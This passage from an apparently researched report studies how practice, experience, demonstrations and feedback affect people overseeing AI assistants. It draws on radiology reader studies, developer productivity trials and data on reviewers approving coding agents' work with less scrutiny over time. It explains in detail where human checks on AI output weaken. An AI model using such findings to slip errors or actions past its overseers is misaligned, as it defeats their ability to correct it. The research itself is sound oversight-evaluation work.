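| 8 from other specialties | 63.9% | 64.4% | 72.8% | 8.9 points | 8.4 points |

Lee and colleagues compare the AI-assisted test with the second test, which gives a gain of 4.6 points. Comparing it with the first test would credit the AI with 7.8 points, including 3.2 points that the doctors had gained before using it.

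The choice of baseline also affects who seems to benefit. The radiology residents and the other doctors improved by similar amounts over the first test, 7.2 and 8.9 points, but the other doctors improved almost three times as much as the residents over the second. Self-study had helped the residents but made little difference to the others, who may have known too little about ultrasound to learn from labeled images alone.

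The choice of baseline matters even more for specificity, which averaged 65.7% on the first test, 73.1% on the second and 74.3% with AI. The apparent gain from AI is 8.6 points measured from the first test but only 1.2 points from the second. The choice hardly matters for sensitivity, where the gain is 7.0 or 7.6 points. However, the rise in specificity after self-study was not statistically significant, because the doctors varied so much.

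Even the 4.6 points may not all come from the AI. The doctors were seeing the same 120 images for the third time, and no group took this last test without the AI. If repetition alone would have added another point, the AI's contribution would be 3.6 points. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect. The 3.2-point rise after self-study could also come partly from repeating the test.

The experiment also does not show whether self-study changed the gain from the AI, since nobody used the AI before studying. The 7.8-point figure compares trained doctors with the AI to untrained doctors without it, so it combines the effects of training and the AI.

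### How much practice recent studies gave

Recent reader studies differ greatly in how they prepare readers. Of four examples, a study of British breast screening prepared them most thoroughly. In British screening, two people normally examine each mammogram, and a further review, called arbitration, settles disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second person with an AI system and had 22 specialists arbitrate in pairs. Beforehand, the specialists saw 100 cases with the AI's decision, the true outcome and the location of any cancer.

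The other three studies either gave readers much less practice or reported none. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists look for lung nodules with and without boxes drawn around suspicious areas. Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, tested an AI assistant for CT scans with radiologists in the United States and Japan. Ajmera, Onkar and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Deep Learning Model for Detecting Chest Pathologies*, had three readers interpret 4,476 chest radiographs with and without AI.

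| Study | Familiarization | Order of conditions | Washout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 10-minute video, 100 cases with correct answers, and a 28-case pilot | Cases with and without AI mixed in the same batches | None reported |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 10 practice cases without feedback | Aided first for everyone | At least two weeks |
| Kiraly and colleagues | Introductory presentation and 5 pilot cases | Randomized, with half the cases aided in each session | One month |
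| Ajmera and colleagues | None reported | Unaided first for everyone | One month |

The number of practice cases is a poor measure of what readers could learn from them. Matsumoto's ten cases introduced the on-screen controls, and the readers never found out whether their answers were right. They knew that the boxes had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, but not which ones were wrong. Warren's 100 cases gave readers a chance to see where the AI failed.

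The tests also differed greatly in length. Matsumoto's readers saw only 180 aided cases. Ajmera's readers read thousands of radiographs with the AI, so even a few hundred cases of awkward early use would have had a limited effect on their average. But a long test without feedback does not necessarily teach readers when to doubt the aid.

### What the order may have done to the results

In Ajmera's study, readers' AUC rose from 0.842 without AI to 0.879 with it, and their sensitivity rose from 74.5% to 85.1%. Every reader had interpreted all 4,476 radiographs alone before using the AI, so some of the measured gain could be a practice effect, even with a month's washout between the two readings.

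Matsumoto's study used the opposite order, so practice would tend to make the gain look too small. Averaged over the three radiologists, sensitivity was 80.3% with the boxes and 68.9% without them, while specificity was 81.7% with them and 85.0% without. One radiologist's specificity rose by 18 points with the boxes, but the other two radiologists' specificity fell. The fixed order is unlikely to be the main reason the radiologists differed so much.

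The two studies also had opposite results for reading time. Ajmera's readers were 21% faster with AI, averaging 10.6 seconds per radiograph instead of 13.4. Matsumoto's took 4.9 seconds longer on radiographs where a box correctly marked a nodule. In both studies, however, the second session was faster. The opposite results could reflect a real difference between the aids, which displayed their findings differently, or readers could simply have become faster with practice.

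Kiraly and colleagues balanced the order of sessions, so a general improvement between sessions should largely cancel out. They found an AUC gain of 0.023 in both countries, but it was statistically significant only in the American study. The American radiologists scored 0.72 with the AI, compared with 0.75 for the AI alone. Ajmera's aided readers also scored below the AI alone, which reached 0.912. More practice might have closed part of these gaps, but neither paper tested that.

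Studies do not routinely balance the order of aided and unaided reading. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 reader studies. In four, readers saw the AI's output immediately after giving their own answer, and four others reported no precaution against the effects of seeing images twice. Most of the rest used a washout of one week to six months. The reviewers had some or high concern about bias in half of the studies, mainly because of the order of the conditions, and noted that the aided session often came second.

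Pooled sensitivity rose from about 0.67 without AI to 0.79 with it. When the reviewers left out studies with no washout or no information about order, the rise was similar, from 0.61 to 0.74. This suggests that immediate rereading does not explain most of the average gain, though practice effects are still possible.

### Familiar colleagues and an unfamiliar AI

Warren's specialists had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but only one of the 22 had used AI before. They were used to settling disagreements between human colleagues, but in the study some of the opinions came from an AI. The study therefore compared a familiar procedure with an unfamiliar one, even though the preparation was unusually good.

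After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI as the second reader and 48.0% with two human readers. Specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. Both sensitivities are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months after the mammogram. The AI had flagged many of these future cancers, but the specialists often overruled it.

The specialists decided not to recall 93 women with cancer whom the AI had correctly flagged. This resembles de Hoop's finding, but many of these decisions were understandable. The researchers could check the location of the cancer in 84 of the cases, and in 36 of those the AI had marked the wrong place. In another 24, it had marked only the cancer, so these are the clearest cases of specialists rejecting useful advice.

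The specialists also correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall. Training that only made them trust it more could have reduced that benefit. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 specialists said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Warren and colleagues suggest that feedback on the AI's predictions and the actual outcomes might help readers judge when to trust it. They also expect that any bias in how readers respond to the AI may change with daily use.

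### Does working with an aid teach the task?

An experiment with eight radiology residents tested whether working with a computer aid affected their later unaided work. The residents interpreted 500 chest radiographs, looking for five abnormalities such as collapsed lungs and nodules. They all interpreted the first 150 without help. The researchers then divided them into two groups of similar ability and experience. One group interpreted the next 200 with a CAD system, and the other interpreted them without it. Both groups interpreted the final 150 without help.

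The system helped the residents while they had it. Accuracy was 86% in the aided group and 81% in the unaided group, and sensitivity was 53% in the aided group and 43% in the unaided group. Once the system was gone, accuracy was 80% in both groups. Sensitivity was 44% among residents who had used the system and 46% among those who had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Unlike an ordinary two-session crossover, this design had one group work unaided throughout, so comparing the groups at the end gives a direct estimate of this carryover, λ_A in the earlier notation. The estimate is about zero for accuracy and minus one percentage point for sensitivity, before rounding of the two percentages. The residents did not seem to learn the task from the system or to become worse without it.

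The experiment cannot rule out modest effects in either direction. Even if every reading were statistically independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity would run from about −6 to +4 points. The true uncertainty is greater, because the readings came from only eight people. The experiment also gives no information about λ_U, the carryover from unaided work to later aided work, so it does not show that a crossover would have been unbiased.

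Other experiments suggest that people can learn from an aid when it is part of a training program. The review *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes one in which 12 residents learned to assess breast ultrasound images. After training, those who had learned with a CAD system scored an average of 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

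Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, describes mixed results among medical students. Students who trained with AI became better at identifying hip fractures, but in a separate experiment on chest radiographs, those who had used AI did no better than a control group. The hip fracture group had trained on 100 cases and the chest group on only 15. The review also notes that identifying a fracture is a yes-or-no task, whereas the chest software had to detect several findings and was less accurate.

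The amount of practice cannot be the whole explanation, since the eight residents showed no lasting improvement after 200 aided cases. Their task also involved several abnormalities, which may have made the marks harder to learn from. Oversight evaluators would therefore be unwise to assume that carryover is either zero or large. It may depend on whether the assistant shows people something they can later look for on their own.

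### Experience in the specialty and experience with the tool

Reader studies usually report experience as years of practice as a doctor or radiologist. This measures experience with the task, which can be very different from experience with the aid. Warren's specialists were experts in mammography, but nearly all were new to AI. De Boo's readers included residents who had little experience with chest radiographs but had already taken part in CAD studies.

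The two kinds of experience can affect the gain in opposite directions. Zhao and colleagues grouped readers by their years of experience and pooled the results:

| Years of experience | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 10 or more | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

The most experienced readers gained least, perhaps because they missed fewer cancers to begin with. This is only suggestive, because the groups came from partly different studies and their confidence intervals are wide. Even if more experienced readers do gain less, getting used to an AI system could increase the gain, because it could raise readers' aided performance without changing how well they read alone.

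A Japanese team made a similar distinction for mammography, according to Health Imaging's *Utilization training improves CAD effectiveness* (2008). The team concluded that effective use of CAD requires both the ability to interpret mammograms and an understanding of how to use the software. They considered training in how to operate it insufficient and wanted users to learn its limitations too.

Comparisons of senior and junior readers often mix experience reading images with experience using the aid. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compares seven breast radiologists with 13 residents. The radiologists had an average of 9.9 years of experience in breast imaging, and five of them had also used CAD in clinical work. The second-year residents had never worked in breast imaging. If one group gained more from CAD than the other, the difference could therefore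 come from knowledge of mammograms, knowledge of CAD, or both. Comparing the five radiologists who had used CAD in clinical work with the two who had not would better isolate experience with the tool, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

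## How does performance with an AI assistant change as people gain experience?

Most reader studies include too few people who have already used the aid to show how longer use affects performance. Research outside medicine covers a wider range of experience, from minutes with a chatbot to months with a coding agent, but much of it measures speed or habits rather than how well people judge an AI's work.

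### A few minutes with a chatbot

Riedl and Weidmann took their main data from an experiment in which every participant answered three multiple-choice questions alone, then nine more with either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Any gain from warming up on the first three questions would therefore make the AI look more helpful than it was.

The experiment also had a randomly assigned group who worked alone twice before they got the AI. Riedl and Weidmann added 3,056 answers from this group and fit a model with three phases: alone, alone again, and with AI. People did slightly worse in the second solo phase than in the first. Riedl and Weidmann attribute this to fatigue rather than learning, and conclude that their main results slightly understate the benefit of AI.

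This makes it unlikely that practice at the questions inflated the gain. But fatigue may have hidden a little learning in some people. The check also covers only practice without the AI, so it doesn't show whether people were better at using the chatbot on their ninth question than on their first.

Participants also differed in how much they had used chatbots before. Those whose prompts showed more awareness of what information the AI had and what it still needed performed better with the AI, but not measurably better alone. Riedl and Weidmann argue that this awareness isn't just experience with chatbots, partly because the same person got better responses on questions where their prompts showed more of it than usual, which a fixed amount of past experience can't explain. Experience could still explain why some people write such prompts more often than others.

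### Several rounds with an AI teammate

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. Each member controlled one kind of movement and saw only part of the surroundings. Ten teams had three ordinary participants. Another 12 had two participants and "Alice", a human expert at the task whom the researchers introduced as an advanced AI.

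Every team flew three sessions. The all-human teams passed more rings overall than the human-AI teams. Their lead was not statistically significant in the first session (p = 0.11), but it was in the second (p = 0.003) and third (p = 0.001). Qin and colleagues conclude that all-human teams benefit more from experience than human-AI teams.

The evidence that one kind of team improved more than the other is weaker than it looks. Performance did not change significantly across sessions in either kind of team (p = 0.08 for all-human teams and 0.06 for teams with Alice). A lead that is significant in one session but not in another doesn't show that one group improved more. To show that, the researchers would have to compare the two groups' changes directly. The teams also differed in how much they could improve, because all three members of a human team could get better at the task, while Alice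 was already an expert.

Over the sessions, participants trusted Alice more and rated her as more helpful and a better leader, even though their teams kept scoring lower than the all-human teams. Evaluators should therefore be careful about treating growing trust in an assistant as a sign that people have learned to use it well.

Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested repeated play with an AI partner in a cooking game. Fifty people each played four rounds in each of two virtual kitchens, with ten people in each of five conditions:

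- The person could edit the AI's decision rules after each round.
- The AI retrained itself on the person's play after each round, and the person saw its new rules.
- The AI stayed the same, and the person could see its rules.
- The AI stayed the same, and the person could not see its rules.
- The AI was a neural network that stayed the same and whose workings the person could not see.

In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other. No group improved significantly there over the four rounds. In the other kitchen, where cooperation was optional, only the two groups whose AI could change between rounds improved significantly.

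The three groups with an unchanging AI are the closest to an ordinary oversight evaluation, because their scores could rise only if the people learned. They showed no detectable learning, but with ten people per group, a moderate amount could have gone undetected. In the other two groups, a rising score could come from improvement in the player, the AI, or both.

Experience may also make performance worse at first. In the kitchen with the barrier, people who could edit the AI's rules scored lower after the first round but recovered by the last. Paleja and colleagues describe this as a trend and recommend studying more rounds. If the pattern is real, a two-round study would have made experience look harmful.

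Both experiments measured how well people and a teammate performed a task together. Participants were not asked to judge whether the AI's output was correct, so the results are only indirect evidence about oversight.

### Tens of hours with a coding tool

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has studied longer use. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip usually decided whether they could use AI on a task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The tools, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current AI, but the study's analysis of experience is still useful.

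Becker and colleagues found little evidence that inexperience with Cursor explained the slowdown. It was a plausible explanation because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, though METR gave them basic training. But developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and excluding up to the first eight AI-allowed tasks from each developer made little difference. The slowdown also didn't clearly shrink over the first 50 hours of Cursor use.

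Developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor use completed tasks about 25% faster with AI, but this group consisted of a single developer. After publication, a second developer corrected their reported experience, telling the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the study began. AI had slowed this developer down, and including their tasks in the over-50-hour group brought the estimated speedup to about zero.

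Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At that rate, they would pass 50 hours in two and a half weeks. Claude Code differs from the tool studied, but a study that stops at 50 hours may still miss most of the experience that regular users have.

Becker and colleagues also note that long use might weaken people's ability to work without AI. Suppose a developer takes 60 minutes on a typical task, with or without AI. A year later, the developer still takes 60 minutes with AI but 75 minutes alone. AI now appears to save 20% of the time, although the developer is no better at using it. This loss of skill would increase the measured gain, whereas task practice tends to shrink it.

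The developers also did not learn from using the tool how much it helped them. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

### When experienced users won't work without AI

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It again randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI.

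| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The first two rows, a slowdown followed by a speedup, are not clear evidence that the same developers got faster with experience. The first estimate includes six developers who did not return, and the second is uncertain enough to be consistent with no speedup. The tools also improved between the two estimates, so a developer could have become faster by using a better agent, without having learned anything.

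Another problem with the follow-up was that some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their tasks unaided. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work unaided.

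In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour unaided. AI would save 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, an average of 30%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks on which AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining eight is 22.5%. Random assignment can't correct this underestimate, because the developer withholds the tasks before any are assigned.

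METR therefore thinks its new estimates are probably too low and only very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speedup of about 20% after adjusting for differences between tasks and developers, compared with 6% overall. It deliberately used values that favored a high speedup, to see how much selection could matter, so the 20% isn't a best estimate.

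METR measured how long people took to finish their work, not whether they caught the AI's mistakes, but the selection problem could easily affect oversight evaluations too. If researchers recruit people who use an assistant every day and ask them to judge half the items without it, those who depend on it most may decline to take part or put little effort into the unaided half. Declining would remove some of the people who might benefit most from the assistant, while low effort would lower unaided accuracy and make the benefit look too big.

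### Months of supervising coding agents

Data on coding agents bear more directly on oversight. An agent such as Claude Code edits files and runs commands, and the user can approve each action or let the agent proceed automatically. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of the agent's steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%.

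Experienced users may have stopped checking every action in advance and started watching for signs of trouble instead. Someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt, because they can refuse it beforehand. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) also notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so part of the change may just come from users adjusting the settings to suit themselves as they get to know the product.

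Interruptions are also only a small part of how people supervise these agents. In the real coding sessions collected for *SWE-chat* (2026), users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, often by asking for corrections once the agent had finished. Users have to supervise both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) explains that the effects of an action may never appear in the finished code. For example, a developer could review the code carefully and still miss that the agent had deleted a file elsewhere.

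We can't tell from these rates whether supervision got better or worse without also knowing which actions were harmful and how many of those actions users stopped. A user who interrupts 9% of steps might stop every harmful step or none.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed code changes) from coding agents in 2025. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. The average reviewer approved 30.5% of agents' pull requests in the earlier period and 36.6% in the later one. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers and fell for 28%.

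Reviewers also left fewer comments on specific lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. The drop was concentrated among reviewers whose approval rate had risen most. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people inspect the code less carefully after a run of good experiences.

They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and that the agents received updates during the period. If the code improved, reviewers would be right to approve more of it and would have fewer problems to comment on. Even when reviewers are equally careful, more approvals tend to mean fewer comments, because a change that needs no correction needs few comments. The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time spent waiting in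 a queue, so it doesn't show that reviewers were looking more closely.

The reviewers became more willing to approve code. Specificity rose if the additional approvals went to sound code, and sensitivity fell if they went to faulty code. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

### Selection and learning among experienced users

Experienced users may differ from new ones because they have learned, or because they were different to begin with. The average success rate among a tool's users rises when those who have little success with it give up, just as a study's average rises when researchers drop weak overseers. For example, suppose half of a chatbot's new users succeed in 60% of their conversations and the other half in 80%. If the stronger half are twice as likely to stay, the average success rate rises from 70% to 73.3% even though nobody has improved.

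Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations with Claude from one week in February and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else. The longer-standing users were about five percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was about three points among people doing the same narrowly defined tasks, and about four when Anthropic also accounted for country, type of use and choice of model.

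These adjustments make it less likely that experienced users do better only because they bring easier tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the adjustments can't rule out that early adopters were more skilled from the start, or that less successful users had left. The measure of experience is also rough, since someone who signed up a year ago may have used Claude every day or only twice.

The outcome doesn't measure oversight either, because Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. If both Claude and the user missed an error, the conversation could still count as a success. The longer-standing users were also less likely to hand whole tasks to Claude and more likely to work through them in several steps. This doesn't necessarily contradict the rise in automatic approval among Claude Code users, because the two results come from different products and measure different behavior.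 A user can approve an agent's actions automatically and still correct it often.

A simple model shows what researchers gain by following the same people. Let person i's score at time t be

Y(i, t) = a(i) + L(e) + C(t),

where a(i) is the person's stable ability, L(e) is what they have learned from experience e, and C(t) is everything that changes for everyone over time, including the quality of the AI.

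When researchers compare experienced and new users on the same day, as Anthropic did, C(t) cancels out, but the difference still includes any difference in stable ability. Following the same people over time, as with Yu's reviewers, cancels out a(i) instead, so the change still includes C(t). It also measures change only in people who stay. The 400 reviewers had kept reviewing agents' code, and others who tried it once or twice might have changed differently.

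Yu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of experience from that of time by including both in a statistical model for each reviewer. Experience predicted approval, but the date did not. However, the two effects are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows over time.

They also compared how often reviewers approved human-written code in the same projects. From January to July 2025, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% to 41.7%, while the rate for human pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This is good evidence that reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. It doesn't show whether habituation or better agents caused the rise, since both would raise approvals only for the agents' code.

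### When the assistant is updated

An update to an AI assistant can invalidate some of what people have learned about it. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* by Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), which Riedl and Weidmann cite on people's mental models of AI, concerns a tradeoff between an AI's performance and its compatibility. An update is compatible if the new version is still right where users have learned to rely on the old one. A new version can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes where people have stopped checking.

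A hypothetical assistant gives verdicts on two equally common kinds of item, facts and arithmetic. Its first version is right on 98% of the facts and 60% of the arithmetic. An overseer working alone is right on 75% of the facts and 80% of the arithmetic. With practice, the overseer learns to accept the assistant's verdicts on facts and to do the arithmetic alone, much as Bowman's participants came to trust their model's facts but not its arithmetic. The developer then releases a version that is right on 85% of the facts and 90% of the arithmetic. The assistant's overall accuracy rises from 79% to 87.5%.

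| Overseer | Accuracy before the update | Accuracy after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| Experienced, keeps the old habits | 89% | 82.5% |
| New, accepts every verdict | 79% | 87.5% |

After the update, the experienced overseer's gain falls from 11.5 points to 5, even though the assistant has improved, while the newcomer's rises from 1.5 points to 10. Practice would therefore appear to help a great deal in an evaluation before the update and to hurt in one just afterwards. The experienced overseer could recover by accepting the arithmetic too, but would first have to notice that it had become reliable, which is difficult for someone who no longer looks at the assistant's answers.

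Riedl and Weidmann's dataset of fixed AI recommendations suggests that performance with an assistant depends heavily on which items the assistant gets wrong. People with AI advice did worse than people without it on every item the AI got wrong. Riedl and Weidmann therefore expect a person's accuracy with AI to shift if the AI's error rate changes, but they did not test this by switching anyone to a different AI partway through.

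The cooking game is closer to a direct test, since in one condition the AI retrained between rounds while the same person kept playing with it. Those players improved in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, so changing a familiar AI doesn't have to be disruptive. But the conditions were favorable, because the AI adapted to each player, players could look at its new rules before the next round, and the researchers restored the old version whenever retraining made it worse. Users of commercial assistants usually get an update designed for everyone, and may not know which of the assistant's weaknesses have changed.

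Model updates also make experience harder to interpret in field data. Anthropic's sample came from the week it released Claude Opus 4.6, about three months after Opus 4.5. People who had signed up at least six months earlier had started before either model was released, so some of what they knew about Claude's strengths and weaknesses came from using earlier models.

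## Does it matter what overseers see during practice?

Overseers who saw an assistant fail during practice may treat its advice differently from those who saw only successes. This can affect how often they accept both correct and incorrect advice.

### Accepting right and wrong advice

Suppose an overseer answers yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right with probability p. The overseer accepts right advice with probability a and wrong advice with probability b. Because there are only two possible answers, an overseer who rejects wrong advice gets the question right. Accuracy is then

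accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b).

The term p·a covers cases where the overseer accepts correct advice, and (1 − p)(1 − b) covers cases where the overseer rejects wrong advice. The table applies the formula to three invented overseers.

| Overseer | a | b | Accuracy if p = 0.9 | Accuracy if p = 0.75 | Accuracy if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.95 | 0.80 | 87.5% | 76.3% | 57.5% |
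| Selective | 0.88 | 0.50 | 84.2% | 78.5% | 69% |
| Wary | 0.75 | 0.35 | 74% | 72.5% | 70% |

Each of the three overseers scores highest in one of the columns, even though they behave the same way in every column and only the share of errors in the test changes. If all three would score 70% unaided, the trusting overseer gains 17.5 points when the AI is right 90% of the time and loses 12.5 points when it is right half the time.

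Overseers can also score higher on a test with few errors just by becoming more trusting. If practice makes an overseer ten percentage points more likely to accept advice, whether it is right or wrong, their accuracy changes by (2p − 1) times ten points, where p is the share of advice that is right. Accuracy rises by eight points at p = 0.9 and does not change at p = 0.5. At p = 0.9, the overseer would seem to have learned to use the assistant well, despite being no better at telling good advice from bad.

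The distinction between trust, reliance and accuracy therefore matters. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance, described by a and b, is what overseers do with the advice. Practice can change trust without changing reliance much. Accuracy depends on reliance and the share of errors, so the same change in reliance can raise accuracy in one test and lower it in another.

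### Demonstrations that show only successes

Some researchers choose their demonstrations to make people trust the assistant. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI software and once without it, at least four weeks apart. Beforehand, the researchers showed them five cases in which the AI had correctly marked an aneurysm, partly to build trust in its accuracy. In the test, the AI made at least one false mark on half of the scans.

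The false marks strongly influenced the least experienced readers. Without the AI, they were certain in 19 of 30 ratings that the places it had falsely marked contained no aneurysm. With the AI, they were certain in only seven. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 both times.

The AI still raised the whole group's sensitivity from 88% to 97%, while specificity stayed at 79%. The least experienced readers found 69% of aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

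All nine readers saw the same demonstration, so the experiment can't show how much it led them to accept false marks. But the demonstration was a poor guide to ordinary use. Aneurysms are rare, and Kim and colleagues estimate that only about a tenth of the findings such software reports in practice would be real. Many readers also assumed that a commercial product would miss very little, and the five successes they saw in the demonstration gave them no reason to doubt this. The researchers did not test how readers respond when the AI misses an aneurysm.

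Dratsch and colleagues used a similar approach in an experiment that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
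|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups differed mainly in how they handled wrong suggestions, so the gap between them depends on what share of a test's suggestions are wrong. At these rates, with 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the last 40 mammograms, the very experienced readers would lead the inexperienced ones by about 9.5 points. If only 10% were wrong and readers responded in the same way, the lead would be 4.9 points.

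Like the aneurysm experiment, this one had no group with a different introduction, so it can't show whether the ten correct suggestions made matters worse. A run of successes can also be realistic. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, a new user has an 82% chance of seeing ten correct answers in a row. Researchers studying how such users respond to a rare error might reasonably begin with a run of successes, but they shouldn't apply the result to overseers who have already seen the assistant fail.

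### Letting trainees see failures

Psychologists who study automation have tested whether seeing failures during training makes people more careful. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. A computer aid raised an alarm when something went wrong and diagnosed the fault. The students could check the diagnosis against the system's tank levels, gas flows and recent history.

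The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the others. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then gave a wrong diagnosis for another.

When the aid missed a fault for the first time in the test, 80% of the students who had only received the warning failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced missed alarms in training. At the second missed alarm, the rates were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned seem to have learned from one failure during the test most of what the others had learned in training.

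An error near the start of a test can train overseers, so the order of items can affect an evaluation's results. Suppose two studies use the same 30 items, and the assistant is wrong on three of them. If those three come at the beginning in one study and at the end in the other, overseers may handle the remaining items differently.

The training did not help the students catch the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of them accepted it, with almost equal numbers in each group. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment by their research group, in which trainees experienced wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

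An AI critic that reviews answers can fail by missing a flaw or by objecting to something that is fine. If overseers practice only on items where the critic raises false objections, they may learn to check its objections but still assume that an answer is sound when the critic raises none. Reporting only that the practice items "included errors" would therefore omit an important detail, which is the kind of error overseers saw.

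Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, ran a larger experiment with a similar simulation, randomly assigning 88 students to four groups. Every student received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. By then, some had seen five correct diagnoses and others 20, and half had also seen a wrong one at the start. The table shows how many students accepted the final wrong diagnosis.

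| Experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One early failure significantly reduced the share who accepted the wrong diagnosis, although this difference is based on only 11 mistakes in total. A longer run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference, somewhat contrary to the researchers' expectations.

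Among the students who saw 20 correct diagnoses, an early failure changed trust far more than it changed checking. Reported trust dropped sharply after the failure, recovered slowly, and never reached the level of the other group. But students who had seen the failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92% for the others. Someone with only the trust ratings might have expected a much larger difference in behavior.

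Checking didn't perfectly predict accuracy either. Five of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading that could have shown it was wrong, but four of these five seem not to have taken them in. Click logs from an oversight evaluation could be misleading in the same way, since an overseer may open all the sources behind an AI's claim without reading them properly.

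*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that people's bias toward automated advice occurs in experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Reichenbach's results are consistent with this if preventing the bias means eliminating it, because two students accepted the wrong diagnosis even after an earlier failure. But a fall from 20.4% to 4.5% would be large enough to change the result of an oversight evaluation.

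Seeing failures during practice may also make overseers reject good advice. In a hypothetical example, seeing a failure lowers b by 16 points, about as much as in Reichenbach's experiment, and lowers a by two points. If the assistant is right 75% of the time, accuracy rises by 2.5 points. If it is right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by 1.1 points, because the overseer has far more good advice to reject. The training could still be worthwhile if the rare errors are dangerous, but it would look harmful in a study that reported only overall accuracy.

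### Telling overseers the correct answer

Overseers can learn from a failure only if they find out about it. In the spacecraft simulation, the alarm stayed on if a student ordered the wrong repair. But someone who checks a chatbot's claims may accept a false one and never discover the mistake unless they get outcome feedback.

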